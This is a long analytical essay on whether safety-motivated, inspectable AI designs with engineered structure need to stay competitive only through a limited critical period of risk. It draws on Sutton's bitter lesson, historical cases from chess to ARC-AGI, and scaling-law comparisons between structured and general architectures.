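# Must a safer AI design stay competitive forever, or only through the critical period?

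## What does the bitter lesson grant to built-in structure?

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, and that these systems eventually lose to simpler methods that make better use of growing computing power. People who worry about dangerous AI often read this as bad news. Some of the most natural ideas for making AI safe involve assembling it from parts that people have designed and can inspect, and if systems of that kind always lose, nobody will use them.

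Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps for a while. AI may also be at its most dangerous for only a limited period. If a safer design can stay competitive through that period, it might not matter much that other designs eventually overtake it.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton draws the lesson from four observations about seventy years of AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to put knowledge into their systems.
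2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and the researcher enjoys it.
3. In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Search here means trying many possibilities, as a chess program does when it looks ahead through millions of positions. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers to fit data or experience. Sutton singles out these two methods because they can make use of almost any amount of extra computation. His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

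Sutton's explanation is economic. The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get better results. But over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that the price halves every two years. By the end of a three-year grant, the same money buys almost three times as much computation as it did at the start, and a clever hand-made rule may well help more than that. After ten years, the money buys thirty-two times as much, but the rule helps no more than it did at first.

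Sutton writes that building in human knowledge and exploiting computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to", for three reasons. Time spent on one is not spent on the other. Researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. And human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at exploiting computation. Money and deliberate hiring could address the first two problems. The third is harder to get around because the added complication is a property of the designs themselves.

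He also warns researchers to stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or other agents, because he thinks the contents of minds are too complex for such accounts. In his view, they should build in only methods that let a system discover these things. This is a direct argument against any plan to make AI understandable by having it think in steps that people recognise.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of whether general-purpose models replace specialised ones, classes Sutton's argument as historical and complains that both sides of the debate have mostly relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations. That seems fair, since Sutton picked four fields in which general methods had won and did not count the fields in which they had not. Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert, offers integer factorisation as a counterexample in his notes on Sutton's essay, because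 human insight into that problem has contributed far more than faster chips. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports a blunter objection from the researcher Csaba Szepesvári, who says that the history of AI is too short to support the rule and that the real bitter lesson is that nobody can predict what will work. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the lesson assumes endless data from an unchanging world, and that built-in knowledge beats raw computation where data are scarce and conditions change.

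Still, new cases keep appearing. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained language models to reason by reinforcement learning, found that a model with 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needed a hand-designed reward before it would structure and check its reasoning. A model with one trillion parameters learned to do both without the extra reward. Sutton would have predicted that the reward would help the smaller model and become unnecessary at larger scale, though two models from one team don't prove a law.

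### What "safer" and "competitive" mean

Engineered structure is anything that designers fix in an AI system's architecture or form of reasoning instead of letting the system learn it. A general method has little built-in knowledge and improves with more computation. The difference is one of degree. Even the vision systems Sutton praises keep some engineered structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across an entire image.

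People sometimes choose structure for reasons other than performance. A bank can decide on loans with a scorecard, adding points for a steady income, subtracting points for a missed payment, and lending when the total is high enough. A large neural network trained on the same records might predict defaults somewhat better, but the bank may still prefer the scorecard because a clerk can see why the bank turned an applicant down and an auditor can check every line.

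The case for inspectable AI is similar, but the stakes are higher. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that many of the risks of generative AI come from the models' opacity, because people who cannot see a model's internal mechanisms struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. Keep The Future Human proposes combining AI components and ordinary software into larger systems whose workings people can monitor. Some components might still be opaque, but none would come close to general intelligence on its own.

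A design is competitive if it comes close enough in capability and cost to the best alternative that developers would use it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two kinds. A design is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A design can have one kind without the other. Nobody would buy a system that is cheap to train but can't make good decisions, and an excellent system may take so long to train that a rival finishes first. Hubinger cares about competitiveness because doing nothing is also safe, in the sense that it causes no catastrophe directly, but it leaves the world as exposed as before.

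His test for training already has a time limit, because a lead is finite and the team has to be able to sustain the safer procedure only while it is ahead.

The safety tax is the extra cost or lost capability that comes with choosing a safer option over a less safe one. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models each competitor as dividing money between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and outperforming rivals. The tax need not be constant. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems that engineers solve once, such as fireproofing a building with the right materials, with problems like computer security, where defenders have to keep spending because each advance in the technology allows new kinds of attack.

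The critical period runs from when AI could first cause a catastrophe until something lastingly removes that danger. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

### The standard argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that the leaders of the field have taken Sutton's lesson to heart. He thinks the fastest route to more powerful systems will probably remain "one that doesn't shed much light on how those systems work". He believes there is something to learn about how they work, but expects researchers to learn it too late, because whatever helps them understand a system also helps them, probably sooner, to make it more powerful.

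Soares stops short of saying that inspectable designs are useless. The argument that they are, which people more often assume than write down, goes roughly like this:

1. A safer design lowers the risk from AI only if the leading developers use it.
2. Developers use a design only while it is competitive.
3. Designs that people can understand, or vouch for in advance, depend on engineered structure.
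4. As computing power grows, general methods overtake designs that depend on engineered structure.
5. Computing power will keep growing.
6. So designs that people can understand or vouch for will stop being competitive, and developers will drop them.
7. So work on such designs does little to lower the risk from AI.

Researchers in the field take the argument seriously. In *Intentional Design* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, takes care to deny that it wants to hard-wire human ideas into models, and places itself on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson". It rejects the claim that understanding requires engineered structure, and proposes to let the model learn, watch what it learns, and steer the training accordingly. *The Sweet Lesson* looks instead for safety methods that improve with more computation, such as having AI systems debate each other at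 greater length. If either programme succeeds, the conflict between safety and Sutton's lesson mostly goes away.

Someone who doubts both programmes can still reject the conclusion that the safer design is useless, because it does not follow from the earlier steps. Even if developers will one day drop the design, that makes it useless only if they need to keep it forever, and Sutton does not claim in his essay that they do.

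### The limited-time reply

No author seems to have set this reply out in full, so the version here is a reconstruction.

1. Built-in knowledge helps in the short term, as Sutton himself observes.
2. So a design with engineered structure, chosen for the sake of safety, can be competitive for some time.
3. AI threatens catastrophe during a critical period, and that period comes to an end.
4. If the safer design is competitive throughout the critical period, the leading developers can use it for as long as the danger lasts.
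5. Once the period is over, a general method can overtake the safer design without bringing the danger back.
6. So the safer design has to compete only through the critical period, and its defeat in the long run is no objection to it.

Several writers have addressed parts of this question, and Nielsen, though not writing about safety, comes closest on the short run. He points out that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years, twenty or a hundred, so we can't infer from it whether the best approach for the next five or ten years relies on domain knowledge, computation or a mixture. He guesses, though he claims no evidence, that the methods of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue beat the world champion that year using massive search and a great deal of hand-coded chess knowledge.

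The idea that the danger is temporary comes from people proposing safer AI designs. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, called for systems that reason in human-like ways, stay within roughly human limits and contain as little unexplained computation as possible. People could then use these systems to speed up safety research and "exit the acute vulnerable period". In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher who writes as davidad proposed keeping an AI's model of the world separate from its planning, so that people could understand the model and software could check the plans against it. He called the result a stop-gap, and has since replaced most of the details with a later programme. *Safety First* describes the aim as preventing catastrophe first and leaving full alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people actually value)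 for afterwards.

Neither proposal argues from Sutton, and neither makes much of a case for a short-run advantage. Conjecture concedes that its path to general AI is the slower one, and compares its approach to Deep Blue and the mainstream approach to AlphaZero. One reader of Conjecture's proposal asked whether the system could compete with ordinary deep learning and, if not, who would adopt it. Another thought the company would have had to start seven years earlier. davidad remarks that MuZero, a game-playing program with a separate model and planner, could probably still beat the language model GPT-4 at Go. But he acknowledges that MuZero's training doesn't aim to make its model readable to people, so the example supports separating the parts of a system but is little evidence for making them understandable.

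### What the reply has to assume

The reply depends on the right kind of structure having a short-run advantage, and Sutton's essay doesn't quite show that it does. His researchers put knowledge into their systems to get better results, so the improvement is unsurprising. A designer who wants people to be able to inspect a system chooses structure by a different standard, and may accept worse performance from the first day, as the bank does with its scorecard. The safer design need not be the best one available, but it must be close enough that developers will accept the difference. *Bounded AI might be viable* expresses the hope that systems with predictable effects can be built at a minimal sacrifice of short-term profit, but reports that the biggest AI companies are not interested in them.

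The advantage must also last through the critical period. Sutton's remark about a typical research project suggests it would last a few years, while his examples from speech recognition and games span decades. Judging whether either is long enough requires an estimate of the critical period's length.

The lead from built-in structure must also come in the years when it is needed. Sutton's short term starts when researchers build the knowledge in and ends when computation has grown enough to make that knowledge unnecessary. The hand-designed reward in *Ring-Zero* was useful at one model size but pointless at about ten times that size. If AI becomes capable of catastrophe only at a scale where today's inspectable designs have already fallen behind, their lead will have ended before anyone needed it. Designers could devise new structure for each new scale, since Sutton's account doesn't rule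 out built-in knowledge helping again, but a fast takeoff might not leave them enough time.

Finally, the danger has to end. If it doesn't, some developer will switch to a general method once it overtakes the safer design, and the catastrophe will only have been delayed by a few years. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) gives some reason for hope. Cotton-Barratt expects the necessary safety tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, then fall as researchers and their AI systems learn how to build minds that need little supervision, though he says he is not very confident of this. A lower tax would give developers less reason to go without safety, although they could still build dangerous AI.

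## How long have hand-built designs stayed ahead?

We can estimate how long Sutton's "short term" lasts by taking fields in which a design with a lot of engineered structure was once the best available, and counting the years until a design with less structure beat it. A lead of decades might well cover the critical period, but a lead of a few months probably wouldn't.

### Sutton's four cases

The cases in Sutton's essay are hard to date. For chess he gives 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but that is when search overtook the best human player. Search may have overtaken the programs that relied on human understanding of chess much earlier, and Sutton doesn't say when those programs first led. Since he counts seventy years of AI research up to 2019, the programs' lead can't have lasted more than about half a century.

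Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, which fits the program AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game so that their programs would need less search. Programs eventually succeeded through large-scale search guided by a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which they learned by playing against themselves. Here too, we have a date for the end of the hand-built designs' lead but not for its start.

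In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to follow the last. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won, so the knowledge-based systems had little or no lead left by then. But he also says that statistics took over the wider field of language processing only gradually, over decades, which suggests that an approach can lose its lead long before most people stop using it.

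Of the four, only hand-made image features have usable start and end dates. SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, is a fixed procedure for describing small patches of an image so that a computer can recognise them again at another size or angle. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet learned its own features from labelled photographs. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, cites AlexNet as a display of the power of scaling over traditional methods. The period is thirteen years if we let SIFT stand for hand-made features in general, though some others, such as edge detection, are older.

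### Protein structure

Later cases can be dated more precisely. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and predicting the shape from the chain had been an open problem for more than fifty years. Every two years, research groups test their programs on unpublished structures in a blind assessment called CASP. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the round that ran from May to July 2020 and won. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median error of 0.96 ångström for the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

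The designers had built a good deal of biology and geometry into the network. It takes as input an alignment of the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, because positions that change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates the entries in triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A structure module represents each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and its calculations ensure that rotating the whole protein doesn't change the predicted shape.

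AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, just under four years after that contest, and dropped much of this design. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe removing the rigid bodies and the special treatment of rotation, and cutting the processing of alignments to a small fraction of the network. They replaced the old structure module with diffusion, a fairly standard technique in which a network learns to recover the true positions of atoms from positions scrambled with random noise. The new system predicted single proteins more accurately than the last protein-only version, and it could also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules.

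This seems to fit the bitter lesson only in part. The table of pairs and its triangle updates survived almost unchanged. A review of AI in structural biology, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, describes the new structure module as abandoning "almost everything that was believed to make AlphaFold2 successful". But Abramson and colleagues say they had already noticed that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module did little harm to accuracy, so part of the engineered structure had probably never contributed much to the lead. The designers removed it partly because it was awkward to extend to molecules that aren't proteins.

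Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) have since gone further. Their protein-folding model, *SimpleFold*, is built entirely from general-purpose transformer blocks, the standard components of language models, without alignments, pair tables or triangle updates. They describe its performance as competitive with the best existing systems. But they trained the largest version, with three billion parameters, on experimental data and about nine million structures predicted by earlier models, including the hand-built AlphaFold 2. So the general design reached its level partly by learning from the output of the hand-built design it was meant to replace. If that happens in other fields, a useful hand-built design could shorten its own lead, because its output can become training data for its successors.

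Even so, some models still use triangle operations. *TurboPairFormer* (October 2026) presents faster software for computing triangle attention and triangle multiplication in OpenFold3, an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3. Engineers still consider this hand-built structure worth optimising six years after AlphaFold 2 won its contest.

### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (25 July 2024) announced two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof was trained with reinforcement learning, but it worked in a formal language, in which software can check every step of a proof. Together, the systems solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems and earned 28 of 42 points, according to AINews' *AI Achieves Silver-Medal Standard at International Math Olympiad* (2024).

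On 21 July 2025, almost a year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced a gold medal for a version of Google's general language model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The model scored 35 points, the same score OpenAI had reported for its own model two days earlier. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as Luong and Lockhart's, points out that both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

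The problems differed between the two years, so the scores of 28 and 35 points aren't strictly comparable. Willison also describes the Gemini entry as a custom research model. A computer can check a formal proof without anyone having to trust the system that wrote it, whereas a proof in prose needs a competent reader. AlphaProof's work was easy to check because it was written in a formal language, but the olympiad gives no marks for that. Someone choosing a structured design for safety might still prefer AlphaProof, despite its silver-medal score.

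### ARC-AGI-2: structure around a general model

The shortest lead comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. A few examples show one grid turning into another, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. On 3 February 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, announced a score of 72.9% for a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher. That was the highest verified score at the time. As Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, explains, the system works in three steps:

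1. It collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts treat the puzzle as text, some as a picture, and some write a program to solve it. If the early attempts agree, the system stops there.
2. Three judges, all of them copies of GPT-5.2, each read every candidate's full reasoning and choose the two most convincing answers.
3. Each judge's first choice earns two points and the second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the final answers.

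Land wanted judges because the most common answer is often wrong on the hardest puzzles. On the public version of the test, his judges got seven more of the 167 grids right than a majority vote would have. The whole system cost $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, so Land's structure added twenty percentage points for about twenty times the price.

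On 12 February, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported 84.6% for an upgraded reasoning mode, ending Land's lead after nine days. Google released a model on 19 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026), and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reported a score of 77.1% for it.

Nine days somewhat understates Land's lead, because he had submitted his system on 15 December and waited fifty days for the official result. Counted from submission, his lead lasted 59 days. It is also unclear how far Deep Think's win favours less structure. Google calls it a specialised reasoning mode, but its announcement doesn't explain how it works, and it may well involve engineered search of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably the better comparison, and it too passed Land within about two months of his submission.

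Unlike SIFT, which competed with AlexNet, Land's structure wraps around general models and can do nothing without them. When better models appear, someone can put the same wrapper around those. Land expects this to give higher scores, but he also expects the gap between the wrapped system and the best single model inside it to narrow. The wrapper would still fare better than SIFT did. That is little help to people who want to understand AI, though, because the reasoning still happens inside the general models, and Land warns that they can give detailed, plausible explanations for wrong answers.

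He also tried to control how the models reasoned by telling them to identify the objects in a grid, describe the transformation, and then apply it. He suggested patterns to look for, such as symmetry. The system did worse on the hardest puzzles as the instructions became more prescriptive. He suspects that the models put their effort into following the template instead of solving the puzzle, and that they all converged on the same wrong answers. These were informal tests on a single benchmark. Still, the prescribed steps hurt performance from the start, and a fixed sequence of steps that people recognise is much closer to what safety-minded designers want than a panel of judges is.

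Results on ARC-AGI-3, the next benchmark in the series, suggest that the harness (the software that connects a model to the test) can matter a great deal even when the model is very strong. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard harness. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models.

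The two harnesses differ mostly in memory. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after the company turned on the same two features. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with these features, so part of the gain may come from testing them under familiar conditions.

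This software contains no knowledge about the games. It lets the model remember what it has worked out, and Sutton would have little reason to object to that. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded the rules of each game in a compact symbolic shorthand it had invented, and that when another harness allowed it to run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. Researchers used to build such things into AI systems by hand. Sutton wanted systems that could discover such structure for themselves, and Astra seems to be doing so.

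### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks Sutton draws the wrong lesson from the winning systems, because people designed so much of them. His first example in *A Better Lesson*, which he posted about a week after Sutton's essay, is convolution, which spares a network from having to learn what a dog looks like in every possible position in a photograph. Brooks says that if the network had to learn this too, training would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

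Brooks would like researchers to build more into their systems. One image network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no human driver would do that, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had no built-in way to work out an object's true colour from the colours in a picture. Fixing this with a huge set of labelled images would only move the human work into the labelling. People also still design the architecture, the training procedure and, increasingly, the chips. Brooks concludes that we should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

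Sutton can accept a fair amount of this. He grants convolution, and his claim about which approach wins leaves room for people having to design it. The first reader to comment under Brooks's post thought both men were right. The reader wrote that learned image filters had beaten hand-made ones like SIFT, but that researchers still needed to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones, and nobody knew quite how to do that.

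Work on protein folding has since added to the case for Sutton's side. A molecule is the same molecule however it is rotated, much as a dog in a photograph is the same dog wherever it appears in the frame, and building this into the architecture seemed just as sensible. Yet Abramson and colleagues found that they could leave it out, and Wang and colleagues rotated their training examples at random and let the network learn that orientation doesn't matter. The random rotation is human knowledge too, as Brooks could reply, but it now enters through the data and no longer shapes the architecture.

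For safety, I doubt that Brooks's point helps much even if he is entirely right.

Winning systems include human design because it improves performance, and little of it makes their reasoning easier to inspect. For example, knowing that a network uses convolution doesn't help anyone see why it misread a stop sign.

### Have the leads become shorter?

| Field | What people built in | When it led | What overtook it | Length of lead |
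|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Start unknown | Massive search, by 1997 | At most about 50 years |
| Go | Human knowledge, special features of the game | Start unknown | Search and self-play, about 2016 | At most about 70 years |
| Speech | Words, phonemes, the vocal tract | Until the 1970s | Statistical models | Unknown |
| Image features | SIFT and similar recipes | From 1999 | AlexNet, 2012 | About 13 years |
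| Protein structure | Alignments, triangle updates, rigid bodies | From mid-2020 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024, in part | Just under 4 years; triangle updates still in use |
| Olympiad mathematics | A formal proof language | From July 2024 | Gemini and OpenAI models, July 2025 | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Search and judging around general models | Submitted December 2025, announced 3 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 12 February 2026 | 59 days from submission, 9 from announcement |

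The leads in the last column shrink from decades to days partly because the rows measure different kinds of things. SIFT stands for a whole approach to vision, whereas Land's system was one entry on a leaderboard. People have found it useful to wrap search and judging around a language model for longer than the nine days listed for that entry. The drop may still be partly real, since companies now spend far more on general models and release them more often.

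The table can also make leads appear to be shrinking when they are not, because a recent design appears in it only if it has already lost, and therefore lost quickly. Suppose that in every era structured designs keep their lead for anything up to twenty years, with all lengths equally likely. Every design from 1980 has lost by now, after ten years on average. Of the designs from 2020, only those that lasted six years or less have lost, after about three years on average. A list of defeats would show the average lead shrinking by more than two-thirds, even though the true average had stayed at ten years.

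A list of defeated designs omits those that never lose. Breunig's *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its rival Leela used a large neural network that learned chess from only the rules. Stockfish had an excellent hand-built search, but its hand-written rules for judging positions held it back. According to Breunig, its developers borrowed Leela's idea, trained a network hundreds of times smaller, and put it inside their existing search, and Stockfish has been on top since 2020. So the hand-built search stayed competitive after a network replaced the hand-written rules. Sutton could claim this as a victory, since search is one of his two general methods. The lesson we draw therefore depends heavily on how we classify the case after we know the result.

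Breunig also notes that Sutton's four fields all have goals that are easy to measure. A chess game has a winner, and we can compare a transcript with what the speaker said. General methods have less to learn from when nobody can score the result reliably, as in much of the work that organisations do, so hand-built designs might stay ahead longer there. We don't know whether they do, because those fields also lack the benchmarks we would need to compare the two.

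A fairer test would take all the structured designs that were leading in a given year, regardless of what happened to them later, and follow each one. Seven cases can't replace that test, especially when Sutton chose four of them because general methods had won. They do show that at least one lead lasted ten years or more and that a lead can disappear within months. Anyone whose safety plan depends on a long lead therefore needs a reason to expect one in that field.

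## Does the gap between structured and general designs change with scale?

Evidence that the structured design gains as much from extra computation as the general design would be one reason to expect a long lead. Researchers can look for this without waiting for one design to beat the other, by training both at several sizes and comparing how quickly their errors fall as size increases.

### Where two designs cross

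A network's loss measures its error, for example how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Over a wide range, loss tends to follow a power law:

`L(C) = a × C^(−α)`

Here C is the training compute, a is the loss after one unit of compute, and α is the scaling exponent, which determines how steeply the loss falls. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about a fifth. Many fits also add an irreducible loss, which no design can remove because the data are partly unpredictable. If we plot the remaining loss against compute on logarithmic axes, we get a straight line whose height depends on a and whose slope depends on α.

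If a structured design s and a general design g have the same exponent, their lines are parallel. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which one design needs less compute than another to reach the same performance. Here it equals `(a_g/a_s)^(1/α)`, which does not depend on C, so the gain is the same at every scale. A safer design that needs twice as much compute as its rival in a small experiment would still need twice as much in the largest training run.

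If the exponents differ, the lines cross somewhere. Assume that both designs have the same irreducible loss, and set the remaining losses equal:

`a_s × C^(−α_s) = a_g × C^(−α_g)`

Multiplying both sides by `C^(α_g)` and dividing by `a_s` gives

`C^(α_g − α_s) = a_g/a_s`

and taking the root gives the crossover compute, the amount of training compute at which the general design catches up:

`C* = (a_g/a_s)^(1/(α_g − α_s))`

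This describes Sutton's pattern when the general design starts with higher loss (`a_g > a_s`) but improves faster (`α_g > α_s`). If the structured design starts ahead and also has the larger exponent, its lead grows with scale.

In an invented example, the structured design has a loss of 1 after one unit of compute and an exponent of 0.10, while the general design has a loss of 2 and an exponent of 0.15. The crossover is at 2^20, or about a million units. The structured design's compute-equivalent gain is about 100 at one unit of compute, falls to about 10 at a thousand units, and disappears at about a million. The headroom, meaning the factor by which compute can still grow before the crossover, is about a million at one unit and about a thousand at a thousand units. How many years the structured design keeps its advantage depends on how fast developers' compute grows.

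The crossover point is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. In this example the gap is 0.05, which puts the crossover at one million units. If the true gap is 0.04, the crossover moves to 34 million units. It moves to about 100,000 if the gap is 0.06, and to about a trillion if the gap is 0.025.

### Transformers and LSTMs

For language, we have measured scaling curves for both LSTMs and the transformers that replaced them. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps what it remembers in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. The LSTM's designers therefore fixed how information travels through a text, and the transformer drops that restriction. The LSTM still isn't hand-built in the way that SIFT was, because nobody wrote grammar into it.

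Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the easier of two loss thresholds, and 29 times as much to reach the harder one. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer.

The crossover formula puts the intersection of their fits at about 10^13 FLOPs, a thousand times less than the 10^16 at which the fits begin. So if the LSTM ever led on this task, it was only in tiny training runs.

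Most of the other changes they tested gave the same gain at every scale. Rebuilding the transformer with older versions of four components, including the activation function (a simple curve the network applies to its internal numbers) and the method of marking word order, only changed the scaling exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. Most individual changes saved less than a factor of two in compute, and all the constant gains together came to less than a factor of ten. This is mildly encouraging for safer designs, because it suggests people can change a good deal inside a transformer without changing how it scales.

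These models were very small, with at most 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from them to the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs of a large training run in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, all the improvements since the LSTM amount to a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency.

They then varied the exponent gap between the LSTM and the transformer by 25% in either direction. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed and tilted the line around that point, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient *a* fixed instead, which tilts the line around 1 FLOP, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Anyone estimating a crossover should therefore tilt the line around a point where they have data.

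Exponents from different studies are also hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues note that an influential earlier study of transformers, which used a different dataset and split text into tokens differently, found an exponent of 0.154. The gap between the two transformer exponents is more than twice the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents.

The gap may also partly reflect unequal effort. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. A new design built for safety would face the same problem, since the design it competed with would have had years of tuning.

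### Force fields and built-in symmetry

In one case from chemistry, structured designs improved relative to general ones as scale increased. A force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. When the molecule is rotated, the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A network is equivariant if its design guarantees this kind of behaviour, so the network doesn't have to learn it from examples.

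In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples from OpenMol, a collection of molecules with calculated energies and forces. All four pass messages between atoms, but they differ in how much geometry the designers built in. The last column follows from the fitted exponents.

| Network | Built-in geometry | Scaling exponent | Increase in compute that halves the loss |
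|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No symmetry | 0.142 | About 130 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | About 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, in groups of up to four atoms | 0.255 | About 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed shapes that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | Under 6 times |

According to these fits, eSEN, the most elaborate design, trails GemNet-OC until about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOPs and leads from there. This is the opposite of what the bitter lesson would predict, since the design with more detailed geometry starts behind and wins because it makes better use of compute. The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware, which matters because equivariant networks often use chips less efficiently.

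Two other experiments tested whether the same benefit was possible without changing the architecture. In the first, adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry left the compute exponent unchanged and made training take six times as much compute. In the second, the networks trained on 1% of the data for a hundred passes, with the molecules randomly rotated for the unconstrained network. These rotations, a form of data augmentation, prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

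Symmetry may not fully explain the better scaling. GemNet-OC uses simpler geometric quantities than EGNN but scales better, perhaps because it combines information from more atoms at once. In a cleaner test that compared versions of eSEN, those with more detailed geometry had better scaling exponents.

A larger doubt is whether the unconstrained network represents general designs well. It still passes messages between atoms, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because they became unstable at larger sizes. But *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) reports that a transformer with no built-in geometry was competitive with eSEN at predicting energies and forces, and that it learned rotational symmetry almost perfectly. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trains a generic transformer with an objective that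 teaches it how its internal representations should change under rotation. This scaled better than randomly rotating the data, so the penalty that failed for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh may not be the best one available.

The newest results are mixed. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) finds that larger general networks make smaller prediction errors and break the symmetry less. But *Zatom-1* (2026), which presents a general model for molecules and materials, reports in an appendix that a version of its transformer with rotational symmetry built in learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks than the original. The appendix argues that researchers gave up on equivariance too readily after AlphaFold 3 succeeded without it.

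### A closer match between the two designs

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared two transformers that were as similar as possible, except that one had the symmetries of three-dimensional space built in. Both predicted how solid objects would move as they fell and collided in a simulation. Training compute ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs.

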